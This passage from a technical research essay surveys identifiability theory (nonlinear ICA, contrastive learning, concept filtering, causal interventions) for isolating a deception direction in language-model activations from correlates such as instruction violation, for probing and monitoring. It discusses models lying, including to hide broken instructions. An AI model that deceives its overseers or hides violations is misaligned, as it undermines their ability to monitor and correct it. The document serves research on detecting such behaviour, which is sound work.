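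In the linear case, the softmax of Wz requires each latent variable to make a separate, additive contribution to the log-probabilities. If a lie that breaks an instruction affects the next token differently from the separate effects of deception and violation added together, the model needs another latent variable for the combination. If deception and violation affected the next token only through their sum, the activation would only need to carry the sum, so a linear probe would not be guaranteed to separate them, even with perfect labels.

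### Activations as beliefs about concepts

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong et al., 2025) connects activations to concepts without assuming that form. In its model, discrete concepts generate both the text and the next token, and the concepts may depend on one another in any way. The paper shows that the final activation is then approximately a linear function of the log-posteriors, which are the log-probabilities of the possible concept values given the text. The activation therefore reflects how strongly the text supports each possible value.

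The result requires the diversity condition and three others. The text and the next token together must almost determine the concepts. The probabilities of the concepts given a token alone must differ very little from one token to another. Adding different next tokens to the same text must leave the log-posteriors nearly unchanged. Liu and colleagues call these conditions mild, but the matrix that maps log-posteriors to activations is built from the same differences between tokens that the single-token condition keeps small. Reducing those differences therefore shrinks the signal along with the error, and the approximation is useful only if the error shrinks faster.

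One prediction of the theory is that a classifier trained for a concept should align with the change in activation that the concept causes, and much less with the changes caused by other concepts. This held in LLaMA-2 and Pythia models, tested on 27 pairs that each differed in one binary concept. But each classifier learned from the same pairs that defined its concept's direction, and high-dimensional vectors for different concepts are often nearly perpendicular anyway. The result is therefore consistent with the theory but not strong evidence for it.

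The link to log-posteriors is a particular problem for deception. The sentence "I never received your email" reads the same whether or not it is a lie, and Liu and colleagues give a speaker's intent as an example of something a text may leave hidden. When the text is unclear, a good predictor uses correlates as evidence. Suppose that deceptive and honest passages are equally common in the model's training text, and that 90% of deceptive passages violate an instruction, compared with 10% of honest ones. With no other evidence, the probability of deception is 0.9 for a passage that clearly violates an instruction and 0.1 for one that clearly obeys, so violation alone moves the log-odds of deception from −2.2 to 2.2. Even a direction that perfectly recovered the model's belief about deception would therefore respond to violation.

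*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger assumption that the text alone almost determines every concept. The activation is then approximately a linear mixture of the log-posteriors of individual concepts, rather than of combinations of concepts. For 20 binary concepts, this reduces the mixture from about a million terms to 40.

Their method, ConCA, tries to undo the mixture without labels. An encoder maps the activation to a longer vector of estimated log-posteriors, and a linear decoder reconstructs the activation from it. Many different mixtures would reconstruct the activations equally well, so ConCA adds a penalty that favours explanations with few active concepts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) apply a similar penalty directly to their features. ConCA can't do this because a log-posterior of zero means a concept is certainly present, so it applies the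 penalty to an approximate exponential of the estimates instead.

After training on 200 million tokens, the best version of ConCA produced features that had an average correlation of about 0.70 to 0.80 with supervised estimates for 27 counterfactual pairs, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. These results cover five models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. With only a few labelled examples from each of 113 classification datasets, classifiers trained on ConCA features often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant. On eight datasets with a shift between training and test data, ConCA did better in nearly all settings.

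The shifted datasets are the most relevant to deception, although their changes, such as inserted letters and translated text, are unlike a reversal of the relationship between deception and violation. The comparison with supervised estimates is less informative because those estimates come from linear classifiers. If the pairs had differed in both the concept and a correlate, a feature that blended the two would have scored well.

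ConCA needs its sparsity penalty because next-token training does not distinguish between linear mixtures of concepts. Even if a model is wide enough, predicts perfectly and has activations that are an exact linear function of deception and violation, a blend of the two concepts fits its predictions as well as deception alone does. Training can therefore fix the whole space up to a linear map and still leave deception blended with its correlates, so isolating deception requires information beyond the model's predictions.

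## Using labels and contexts to separate concepts

Changes in circumstances can help isolate deception, because they usually affect it differently from its correlates. For example, a persona might make lies more frequent without affecting how often the model breaks instructions. Several identifiability theorems rely on such changes. They assume that the distribution of the latent variables changes with an auxiliary variable u, such as a label, a time or a type of prompt. Each value of u defines a context, and the data from one context form an environment.

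### Two contexts and a linear mixture

Suppose activations are x = As, where s = (d, v) holds the degrees of deception and violation, centred at zero and uncorrelated within each context. Let the columns of A be (1, 0) for deception and (1, 1) for violation.

In the first context both concepts have variance 1. In the second, deception has variance 4 and violation still has variance 1. The covariance matrices of the activations, written row by row, are

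Σ₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and Σ₂ = [[5, 1], [1, 1]].

Neither matrix determines A by itself, but multiplying the second by the inverse of the first gives

Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = [[4, −3], [0, 1]].

The eigenvectors of this matrix, the vectors it only stretches, are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are the directions of deception and violation. This works because Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = A(D₂D₁⁻¹)A⁻¹, where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of the concepts' variances. The eigenvectors are therefore the columns of A, and the eigenvalues, 4 and 1, are the ratios of the variances. The calculation uses no labels for deception and works even for Gaussian concepts, which linear ICA cannot separate from a single dataset.

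If both variances rise from 1 to 4, Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ is four times the identity matrix. Every vector is then an eigenvector, so the second context adds no information. For the second context to help, the variances have to change by different factors.

The recovered direction (1, 0) is the one to add when steering. A probe for the same concept needs different weights, because x = (d + v, v) and only w = (1, −1) gives w·x = d. These weights are 45 degrees from the steering direction.

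### Time-contrastive learning

When the mixing function is nonlinear, covariances are not enough and we have to compare whole distributions. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, gave the first general proof that this can work. Their method applies to time series:

1. Divide the series into segments and label each observation with the number of its segment, τ.
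2. Train a neural network h, followed by a softmax layer, to predict the segment from the observation x.
3. Discard the softmax layer and apply linear ICA to the outputs of h.

The proof assumes that the latent variables are independent within each segment and that the same smooth, invertible function mixes them in every segment. In the simplest case, the log density of each variable is λᵢ(τ)q(sᵢ) minus a constant for that segment. Choosing q(s) = −s²/2, for instance, gives Gaussian variables whose variances change over time. If g is the inverse of the mixing function, the log density of an observation is

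log p_τ(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(τ) q(gᵢ(x)) + log |det J_g(x)| − log Z(τ),

where Z(τ) collects the constants. The middle term contains the Jacobian of g and measures how much g stretches or shrinks volume near x. We can't compute it without knowing the mixing function, but it is the same in every segment. Subtracting the log density for segment 1 therefore removes it:

log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(sᵢ) + constant.

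An ideal classifier gives the left side, because its log-odds between two segments of equal length are this difference. The right side is a weighted sum in which each term depends on one latent variable. With n latent variables, we need n such equations with linearly independent weights, and so at least n + 1 segments. The outputs of h then equal q(s₁), …, q(sₙ) up to an invertible linear map.

So far this resembles the argument for next-token prediction, with segment labels in place of tokens. The independence assumption allows the last step, in which linear ICA undoes the linear map. This works because the q(sᵢ) are independent and cannot be Gaussian, since a valid density requires q to have a maximum. In a simulation with 20 latent variables and nonlinear mixing, the method recovered the variables reasonably well, while three alternatives failed. Recovery became harder as the mixing became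 more nonlinear.

### The general theorem

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, extended the result from time segments to any auxiliary variable. They train a classifier to tell real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u has been shuffled. The classifier's score must be a sum of terms, each of which depends on u and one learned variable yᵢ = hᵢ(x). The theorem has three main assumptions:

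- **Conditional independence.** Within each context the latent variables are independent, so log p(s | u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ, u).
- **Shared mixing.** One smooth, invertible function turns the latent variables into observations in every context. The learned map h must also be smooth and invertible.
- **Variability.** At every point there are 2n + 1 contexts whose effects are sufficiently different. For each context, list the first and second derivatives of every qᵢ with respect to sᵢ. After subtracting the list for one context from the others, the 2n remaining lists must be linearly independent.

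The Jacobian cancels as before, leaving the classifier's score equal to Σᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ, u) minus a term that does not depend on u. Now differentiate with respect to two different learned variables, yⱼ and yₖ. No term of the score contains both, so its derivative is zero, and in every context

Σᵢ [qᵢ″ · (∂sᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂sᵢ/∂yₖ) + qᵢ′ · ∂²sᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ] = c(y),

where c(y) is the same for all contexts. Subtracting the equation for one context removes c(y) and leaves 2n equations for the 2n quantities that multiply qᵢ″ and qᵢ′. By the variability assumption, all of those quantities are zero. In particular, (∂sᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂sᵢ/∂yₖ) = 0, so no true variable can depend on two learned variables. The method therefore recovers each variable separately, up to order and an invertible distortion of its own scale.

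The variability assumption fails when each variable's distribution has the form used for time-contrastive learning and only one of its parameters changes. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove a weaker result for that case, which again leaves a linear map to undo.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) fits the distribution of x in each context directly, using a VAE whose latent distribution depends on u. This identifiable VAE also allows additive noise and fewer latent variables than observed ones. If k parameters of each variable's distribution change with u, the theorem requires nk + 1 contexts with linearly independent effects. The ambiguity from the linear map usually disappears too, for example when the variances of Gaussian variables change. But if the variables are Gaussian with fixed variances and only their means change, any rotation of them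 fits equally well, no matter how many contexts there are. So prompts that only shift the average amount of deception may not be enough to separate it from other concepts.

In simulations with five latent variables and 40 contexts, the identifiable VAE's estimates had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true variables, while three VAEs that ignored the context failed to recover them. Khemakhem and colleagues also built a dataset in which one observed variable was enough to tell the contexts apart. On this dataset, the classifier in time-contrastive learning became very accurate without separating the latent variables, while the identifiable VAE did separate them. High accuracy at recognising contexts is therefore poor evidence of separation. The same shortcut is likely with text, since a greeting or a formatting habit may reveal the persona.

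The theory also fits language only loosely. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their proof for discrete observations after finding an error, so the theorem does not cover tokens. Activations are closer to its assumptions because they are vectors of real numbers, but the latent variables must also be continuous, so we would have to treat deception as a matter of degree.

### How much data the theorems need

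These results assume infinite data. *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2022) proved the first error bound for finite samples under the general contrastive theorem. The bound contains a trade-off, because a larger network can represent the right answer more closely but needs more data to learn it. In a simulation with two latent variables and 5,000 or 10,000 observations, recovery improved as layer width increased from 4 to 64 neurons, then declined.

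Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derived upper and lower bounds that match up to constant factors. The number of observations needed is of order

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²Δ),

where n is the number of latent variables, ε is one minus the average correlation between true and recovered variables, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Δ measures how much the contexts differ, as the smallest KL divergence between the latent distributions of any two contexts. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and doubling the number of concepts roughly doubles the requirement. The unknown constants make it impossible to turn this into a sample size for a real dataset.

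A large Δ does not guarantee that the contexts are useful. In the covariance example with Gaussian concepts, Δ is 0.32 when only deception's variance rises from 1 to 4. It is 0.64 when both variances rise from 1 to 4, even though those contexts cannot separate the concepts. The formula is therefore meaningful only if the contexts also satisfy the variability condition.

Jiang's simulations closely matched the predicted effects of n and Δ, but not the effect of sample size. The error should fall in proportion to the number of observations raised to the power −0.5, but the best exponent in the main experiments was −0.0014. At that rate, ten times as much data would reduce the error by only 0.3%. Jiang attributes the gap to neural network optimisation. If training is the limiting factor, collecting more text may not help.

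### Choosing contexts for text

For text, u could be the type of prompt, the persona assigned to the model, or the position in a conversation. Such labels are often available without extra work because whoever builds the dataset chooses the prompts, but labels that satisfy the assumptions are harder to find.

Conditional independence allows the concepts to be correlated in the data as a whole. Suppose that under one persona 90% of texts are deceptive and 90% violate an instruction, independently of each other, and that under another persona both rates are 10%. If we pool equal numbers of texts from each persona, 82% of deceptive texts violate an instruction, compared with 18% of honest ones. The theorems still apply because this correlation disappears within each persona. But these personas raise or lower both rates together, so the dataset also needs a persona that affects deception and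 violation differently.

The label must also contain information that isn't in the observation. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that a label computed from x tends to make the latent variables dependent. For example, suppose deception and violation are independent, each is present in half of all texts, and a monitor flags every text that contains at least one. Half of the flagged deceptive texts violate an instruction, but all of the flagged honest texts do. Using the monitor's flag as u would create the correlation we want to remove.

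The assumption of shared mixing is doubtful when the label affects the activations. For example, a persona in the system prompt may change the model's wording and internal state as well as how often it lies. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Jacobian terms need not cancel if the auxiliary variable also enters the mixing function. The paper restores the proof by assuming that mixing preserves volume, which makes the Jacobian term zero. Its method then recovers blocks of variables that are independent of each other given the label.

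A persona that adds the same vector to every activation doesn't affect the calculation with Σ₁ and Σ₂, because the covariances stay the same. The calculation fails if the persona changes the direction that represents deception.

### Why one label for deception is not enough

The most obvious auxiliary variable is a label that marks each text as honest or deceptive. It provides two contexts and therefore only one equation:

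log p(x | deceptive) − log p(x | honest) = Σᵢ [λᵢ(deceptive) − λᵢ(honest)] q(sᵢ) + constant.

The left side is, up to a constant, the score of the best possible probe for the label. The right side includes every concept whose distribution differs between honest and deceptive texts. If violation is more common in deceptive texts, it is part of the sum, and we have no second equation to remove it. Two contexts were enough in the covariance example only because the mixing was linear.

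A perfectly accurate label is also a problem because it fixes deception at one value in each context, and the theorems require deception to vary within a context. A more suitable auxiliary variable changes how likely or how strong deception is without determining it. For instance, some prompts could give the model an incentive to lie, which would make deception more likely but still leave some answers honest.

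The number of contexts has to grow with the number of concepts that vary. If 1,000 concepts change, time-contrastive learning needs at least 1,001 contexts and the general theorem needs 2,001. Twenty personas that all raise deception and violation in the same proportion provide fewer than twenty independent equations. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that some variables can keep the same distribution in every context, in which case their method recovers only those that change. Varying ten concepts and holding the rest steady could therefore require only 11 contexts. Filtering datasets by a concept, or intervening on it, can reduce the number of contexts further.

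### When concepts remain correlated within a context

Deception and violation may be correlated even for a single persona and type of prompt. Suppose their correlation is 0.5 in both contexts of the covariance example, while deception's variance still rises from 1 to 4. The eigenvectors of Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ become approximately (1.18, 0.18) and (1.35, 1), instead of (1, 0) and (1, 1). Adding the first vector to an activation raises violation by 0.18 for every unit of deception. The method still finds two distinct eigenvectors, so nothing in its output indicates the error.

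Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, extended the theory to latent variables that depend on one another in the same way in every context. They assume the density

p(z | u) = μ(z) exp(Σᵢ λᵢ(u)Tᵢ(zᵢ) − Γ(u)).

The factor μ(z) can contain any dependence between the variables, but u can only change each variable separately, through the functions Tᵢ. Subtracting the log densities of two contexts removes both log μ(z) and the Jacobian term. In the general model, n + 1 contexts are enough for recovery up to a linear map, but recovering the variables separately may take 2n + 1.

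For Gaussian concepts, this means that the off-diagonal entries of the inverse covariance matrix must stay the same while the diagonal entries change. Suppose there are three contexts, and the diagonal entries for deception and violation are higher by (1, 1) in the second context than in the first, and by (3, 1) in the third. With the same mixing matrix A, the inverse covariances of the activations then differ from those in the first context by

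[[1, −1], [−1, 2]] and [[3, −3], [−3, 4]].

Multiplying the second difference by the inverse of the first gives [[3, 0], [−2, 1]], whose eigenvectors are (1, −1) and (0, 1). Probes with these weights recover deception and violation exactly, however strongly the two concepts depend on each other, because the third context makes up for the lack of independence.

A constant correlation is not enough for this result. In the example where the correlation stays at 0.5, the off-diagonal entry of the concepts' inverse covariance changes from −0.67 to −0.33 when deception's variance rises, so the extension does not apply. For two binary concepts, the corresponding condition is a constant odds ratio. In the training data from the first section, the odds of violation are 81 times higher for deceptive texts than for honest ones, but they are 81 times lower when an operator orders the model to lie and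 the correlation reverses. Texts from both settings help to balance the data for training a probe with labels, but treating the settings as two contexts violates the assumption of shared dependence.

### Earlier tokens as contexts

Language also has a source of variation that requires no labelling, because every token follows a different history. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use that history as the auxiliary variable. They model the activation at token t as a linear mixture of concepts, xₜ = Azₜ, and the concepts as

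zₜ = Σ_τ B_τ zₜ₋τ + Mzₜ + εₜ.

The matrices B_τ describe the effects of concepts at earlier tokens, M describes effects between concepts at the same token, and εₜ is independent noise. Because of M, concepts can remain dependent even when the history is known.

The theorem requires sparse connections instead of conditional independence. Two concepts are connected if they remain dependent once all the others in the model are known. No concept may have a neighbour that is connected to all of the concept's other neighbours. If violation were connected to deception and to everything else that deception is connected to, the theorem would not apply. When the theorem's conditions hold, the concepts can be recovered up to order and scale.

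One of those conditions appears to contradict the model. It requires the concepts at token t − 2 to change the joint density of later concepts in many independent ways, including through terms that involve the concepts at token t. The main result covers a lag of one token, so the concepts at t − 2 can influence those at t only through t − 1. The terms involving the concepts at t are therefore always zero, and the condition cannot hold as stated. The model may still be identifiable for other reasons, such as non-Gaussian noise.

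Song and colleagues fit the model by training a linear autoencoder to reconstruct the activations, with penalties on the size of the noise and the number of connections. In simulations with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, the recovered variables had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. An earlier nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions.

They then trained the method on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M. For example, it found that a feature for "appeals" in legal text tends to precede one for "affirmed". In a test on legal documents, the strongest such connection was 19.95 standard deviations, compared with 0.54 for a regression on ordinary SAE features. On standard SAE benchmarks, the method performed about as well as existing SAEs. These results suggest that the method finds regular sequences in text, but they can't confirm that it separated the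 true concepts, because nobody knows what those are. The theory also assumes that there are no more concepts than activation dimensions. This model has 768 dimensions, but most of the published examples come from a version of the method with 3,072 features.

For deception, counting tokens overestimates the variation, because a lie and the violation that accompanies it often last for a whole passage. If the preceding text affects both concepts in the same way, thousands of tokens may help separate the concepts no more than a second context in which both variances rise by the same factor.

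## Identifying only the concepts of interest

The theorems in the previous section need more contexts for each additional concept that varies, and text may involve thousands of concepts. Someone who wants to monitor deception doesn't need to identify most of them. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) proves that the number of datasets needed can then depend on the number of concepts of interest rather than the number that exist.

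### Concepts as linear functions of a latent space

Rajendran and colleagues assume that an unknown function turns a latent vector z into the observation x, and that x determines z. A concept is a linear function of z, defined by a vector a, and its value for a given text is a·z. It is enough for the concepts of interest to be linear in some such space, and the entries of z don't have to be the true causes of the text.

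The data consist of a base dataset with density p(z) and several filtered ones, called concept-conditional datasets. To filter for a value b, someone estimates the concept in each text, with a Gaussian error of variance σ², and keeps the texts whose estimate is b. The filtered density is proportional to

p(z) exp(−(a·z − b)² / 2σ²).

A dataset can also filter on several concepts at once, which multiplies the exponential factors. For filtered dataset e, subtracting the base log density gives

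log pₑ(x) − log p(x) = Σᵢ [Bₑᵢ(aᵢ·z) − ½Mₑᵢ(aᵢ·z)²] + constant.

M is the environment-concept matrix, with a row for each filtered dataset and a column for each of the n concepts. An entry is 1/σ² if the dataset filters on the concept and 0 otherwise. B is the same matrix with b/σ² in place of 1/σ². A classifier can estimate the left side, as in time-contrastive learning.

The theorem makes two assumptions about the diversity of the datasets:

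- **Enough different filters.** M has rank n, and some weighted sum of its rows is zero in every column while the same weighted sum of the rows of B is nonzero in every column.
- **Separate filters for each pair.** For any two concepts, some dataset filters on the first and not the second, and some dataset does the reverse.

The data then determine the value of each concept in every text, up to order, scale and shift. Nobody has to record which concepts each dataset filters on, because the proof shows that M can be recovered from the data.

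### Why n + 2 datasets are usually enough

Let d and v again be the degrees of deception and violation, and let σ² = 1. One dataset filters for d near 2, another for v near 2, and a third for both near 1. Apart from constants, the three log-ratios are

2d − d²/2, 2v − v²/2, and d + v − d²/2 − v²/2.

Adding the first two and subtracting the third cancels the squares and leaves d + v. The squares give each concept's distance from its target value, and the linear equation helps determine which side of that value the concept is on. Cancelling n squares takes n + 1 filtered datasets, or n + 2 datasets including the base dataset.

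The number of datasets required doesn't depend on the dimension of z, because the rest of z never enters these equations. Its density is part of p(z), which cancels along with the Jacobian of the mixing function. Identifying five concepts therefore takes seven datasets even if z has 1,000 dimensions, whereas recovering all of z would typically take about 1,000 datasets. Adapting the proof for the identifiable VAE to the same five concepts would require 11.

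The total of n + 2 depends on combining filters. If each filtered dataset filters on only one concept, the squares cancel only between two datasets that filter on the same concept at different values. Each concept then needs two filtered datasets, which brings the total to 2n + 1.

The assumption about pairs matters most for separating a concept from its correlates. The proof isolates deception using the datasets that do not filter on it. Together, these datasets must filter on every other concept of interest, so that the proof can hold those concepts fixed while deception varies.

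Suppose instead that every dataset filters on deception and violation together. The chance of keeping a text then depends only on the distance between the text's point (d, v) and the dataset's target point. These distances don't change if we rotate the plane and all the target points together, so any rotated blend of the two concepts fits the data as well as the original concepts do, however many such datasets we collect.

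### Filtering leaves natural correlations in place

Filtering for deception also raises the rate of anything that usually accompanies it. For example, let deception d and a correlate v have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8 in the base dataset, and let the activation be (d, v). To isolate deception, we filter for d near 2 and d near −2, again with σ² = 1. The means of the two filtered datasets are (1, 0.8) and (−1, −0.8). Their difference is 39 degrees from the direction of deception.

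The difference between their log densities, however, is

−½(d − 2)² + ½(d + 2)² = 4d.

Violation drops out because, once we know d, it provides no further evidence about which dataset a text came from. It is more common in one dataset only because deception is. In this example, logistic regression with enough data would find weights proportional to (1, 0). With a nonlinear mixing function, a flexible enough classifier would still recover d. We don't have to filter any dataset on violation or know that it is a correlate.

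This depends on several assumptions:

- The filter must respond to deception alone. If the people labelling the texts also treat violation as a sign of deception, so that they effectively filter on d + 0.5v, the theorem recovers d + 0.5v.
- The activation must determine the concept's value. If it is only a noisy measure of deception, violation becomes useful evidence again.
- The correlation must be imperfect, because the theorem assumes that the base distribution has a density over the whole latent space.
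- The error in filtering must be Gaussian, with the same variance for a given concept in every dataset. A yes-or-no label does not work this way.

Rajendran and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 5,000 samples per dataset. They recovered 2 of 3, 3 of 4 and 4 of 8 latent dimensions, with linear and nonlinear mixing. A linear map from the learned variables explained 94% to 99% of the variance in the true concepts. The average correlation between individual learned and true concepts was lower, from 0.86 to 0.98, so the learned variables still blended the concepts somewhat.

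These simulations are a limited test. Eight dimensions is far fewer than 1,000, and the experimenters built the known filters into the classifier instead of having it learn them. The experimenters also describe the concepts as atomic, meaning one-dimensional. If each dataset filtered on only one atomic concept, n + 1 filtered datasets would not satisfy the first diversity assumption.

### The TruthfulQA experiment

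Rajendran and colleagues also applied their framework to steering LLaMA 7B, an early open model, towards truthful answers. They assumed that the model already represented truth linearly, so the experiment did not test the theorem. They started from Inference-Time Intervention, which takes pairs of true and false answers to the same questions and adds the average difference in activations to the model's attention heads. Their version, the steering matrix, gives more weight to pairs whose questions resemble the current one.

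On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions, the unmodified model chose the right answer 25.7% of the time. Steering with a random direction raised this to 25.8%, with a probe's weights to 27.0%, with the mean shift to 28.8% and with steering matrices to 29.5%. Steering matrices gained only 0.7 points over the mean shift, and they changed the model's predictions more, with a KL divergence from the original of 0.41 rather than 0.27. The benchmark is also a poor measure of truthfulness. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions.

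The argument for the mean shift is that correlates average out. The difference between a true answer and a false one includes the change in truth along with changes in length, tone and other correlates. If those other changes point in different directions in different pairs, they cancel in the average, leaving only the change in truth. More pairs improve the cancellation only if the correlates have no consistent direction.

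In TruthfulQA, true and false answers also differ on average in their surface features. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara et al., 2026) measured six of these features, including negation, hedging and length. A logistic regression on these features alone separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. According to the project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. The average difference between true and false answers therefore includes this difference in negation, and adding more pairs of the same kind would not remove it. The bias is much worse in HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, where false answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3.

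Removing the most biased pairs helps somewhat. Namjoo and colleagues kept 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs, which lowered the AUROC of the six features from 0.715 to 0.528. They then tested classifiers on questions whose false answers had the surface features typical of true ones. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B scored 26.7% after training on the full dataset and 45.0% after training on the reduced one. Even the second score is below chance, so the classifier had probably learned other correlates too.

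*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in logical inference tasks. If most of a model's errors occur in one class, subtracting the model's average activation on failures from its average activation on successes gives a direction for the class label. One remedy is to balance the successes and failures by class.

Xenos and colleagues compare the target concept with other concepts. Their method keeps only the part of the mean shift that lies along directions in which the target class varies more than the other classes do. On the topic-skewed data from the first section, this nearly eliminated the vector's overlap with the topic direction (a cosine similarity of 0.071) and restored most of the lost steering score (to 0.543), without any topic labels. But the method removes only variation that the other classes share,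 so it would keep violation if violation appeared almost exclusively in deceptive texts.

### Recovering a block of concepts

Sometimes the data provide only block identifiability, which separates a group of concepts from the rest. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* considers pairs of observations that share some latent variables, called content, while others, called style, may change. It proves that the content variables can be recovered as one block, even if they depend on one another and influence the style. If the pairs are paraphrases, however, deception, violation and topic all stay the same, so they are in the same block.

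*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) proves that if two blocks are identifiable, so is their intersection. For example, if one set of pairs preserves deception and violation, and another preserves deception and topic, the intersection of the two blocks contains only deception.

Subtracting one block from another is harder. Suppose we have identified one block that contains deception and violation, and another that contains only violation. The theorem lets us isolate deception only if the two concepts are independent. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* similarly proves that identifying the variables that stay the same is not enough, in general, to identify those that change. Finding violation and removing it is therefore not a reliable way to isolate deception when the two are correlated.

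### When only some concepts vary enough

The diversity assumptions of most theorems apply to all the concepts together, so a single concept that fails them can invalidate the whole guarantee. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves a result that holds for some concepts even when others vary too little. The data come in classes, and each class affects only some of the concepts. For any two classes, the concepts that only one affects can be separated from all the concepts that the other affects.

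For example, suppose one type of scenario involves covering up a forbidden action, which affects deception and violation, and another involves careless mistakes, which affect violation and effort. Comparing the two types separates deception from both violation and effort. If the first type also affected secrecy, deception and secrecy could still be mixed together.

Zheng and colleagues require structural diversity to recover every class-dependent concept individually. For deception, this requires a set of classes in which exactly one affects deception and the others together affect every other class-dependent concept. Concepts that no class affects are recovered together as a block. The condition fails if the same concepts always overlap. Zheng and colleagues give the example of dog breeds that all bark and all have fur, where comparing breeds cannot separate barking from having fur.

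The result allows any smooth, invertible mixing function and doesn't require 2n + 1 classes. But it assumes that the learned model has no more links between classes and concepts than the true one. It also assumes that the concepts are independent within each class, so it doesn't apply if lies in the cover-up scenario still tend to break more instructions than honest answers do. The filtering theorem allows any dependence in the base data.

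The method recovered the concepts more accurately in simulations that met the conditions than in those that did not. On image datasets, it found variables that seemed to control features such as sleeve length and heel height. This evidence is weaker because it rests on looking at the images.

### Concept modulation models

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, put many of these results into one framework. An attribute, such as a persona or a filter, selects a modulator, which sets the distribution of the concepts, and the concepts then generate the observation. The central quantity is the attribute potential,

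log p(c | a) − log p(c | a₀),

where c is the vector of concepts, a is an attribute and a₀ is a reference attribute. Suppose two models produce the same data for every observed attribute. Yi and colleagues prove that some transformation of the concepts then turns one model into the other and preserves all the attribute potentials. To find out what a dataset identifies, we can therefore ask which transformations preserve its potentials.

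The framework is especially useful when the attributes vary only some of the concepts. Suppose p(c | a) is proportional to q(c) exp(f(a)·c), where q can contain any correlations and f(a) is the modulator. The potential is then [f(a) − f(a₀)]·c plus a constant. If the differences f(a) − f(a₀) span the whole concept space, the concepts are identifiable up to an invertible linear map and a shift. If they span only a smaller subspace, this guarantee covers only the part of c in that subspace, and the rest can be distorted in any way.

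With concepts (d, v), there are three cases:

| Differences f(a) − f(a₀) | What the data identify |
|---|---|
| Multiples of (1, 0) | d, up to scale and shift |
| Multiples of (1, 1) | d + v, up to scale and shift |
| Both of these | d and v up to a linear map and a shift, so they may still blend |

Adding contexts that vary violation can therefore weaken the guarantee for deception if the analysis treats all contexts alike. The filtered datasets avoid this problem because their potentials also contain squares, which a general linear map would not preserve.

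Yi and colleagues also show when a model that fits the observed combinations of attributes must be right about new combinations. Suppose ten features of a prompt can each be on or off, and each contributes a separate term to the log density of the concepts. Data from the prompt with no features and the ten prompts with one feature each then determine the distribution of observations for all 1,024 combinations. If pairs of features can interact, data from 56 prompts are needed. Researchers could therefore collect data on fewer combinations, but they couldn't rule out further interactions from those prompts alone.

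The theory requires that no attribute rule out any combination of concept values, because ruling one out would make the log-ratios infinite. Perfectly accurate labels, which are also a problem for the auxiliary-variable theorems, violate this requirement. An intervention that sets a concept to one fixed value violates it as well.

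## Using interventions on the concept

Filters and contexts rely on variation that already occurs in text. An experimenter can sometimes change a concept directly, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether the speaker in a text lies. Data from such interventions are most useful when one concept causes another. For example, a model that breaks an instruction may lie to hide the violation, so violations cause some of the deception. Violation and deception are then likely to stay correlated under every persona, and theorems that require independence within each context do not apply.

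Causal representation learning describes these relationships with a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A concept's mechanism is its conditional distribution given its direct causes. An intervention on a concept replaces that mechanism and leaves the mixing function and all other mechanisms unchanged. The concept's effects still change because one of their causes now takes different values. After a perfect intervention, such as the coin toss, the concept no longer depends on its causes, whereas after a soft intervention it still does, though perhaps differently.

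### An example where violation causes deception

Let z₁ be the degree of violation and z₂ the degree of deception, with

z₁ = ε₁ and z₂ = z₁ + ε₂,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Apart from a constant, the log density of (z₁, z₂) is −½ times

z₁² + (z₂ − z₁)².

Each mechanism contributes one square. The matrix of this expression is the inverse covariance, [[2, −1], [−1, 1]].

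Suppose an intervention on violation shrinks the variance of z₁ from 1 to 1/4. The first square becomes 4z₁², so the expression increases by 3z₁² and the inverse covariance changes by [[3, 0], [0, 0]]. This matrix has rank one, meaning that it involves only one linear function of the concepts, z₁. If the activations are a linear mixture of the concepts, their inverse covariance also changes by a rank-one matrix, which gives the weights of a probe for violation.

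Now suppose a soft intervention on deception shrinks only the variance of its noise, ε₂, to 1/4. The expression changes by 3(z₂ − z₁)² and the inverse covariance by [[3, −3], [−3, 3]]. This matrix also has rank one, but it reveals z₂ − z₁, how far deception exceeds the level predicted from violation. A probe for this quantity is a poor deception detector because it gives a text with violation 2 and deception 1 a score of −1, below the 0 it gives a text with neither.

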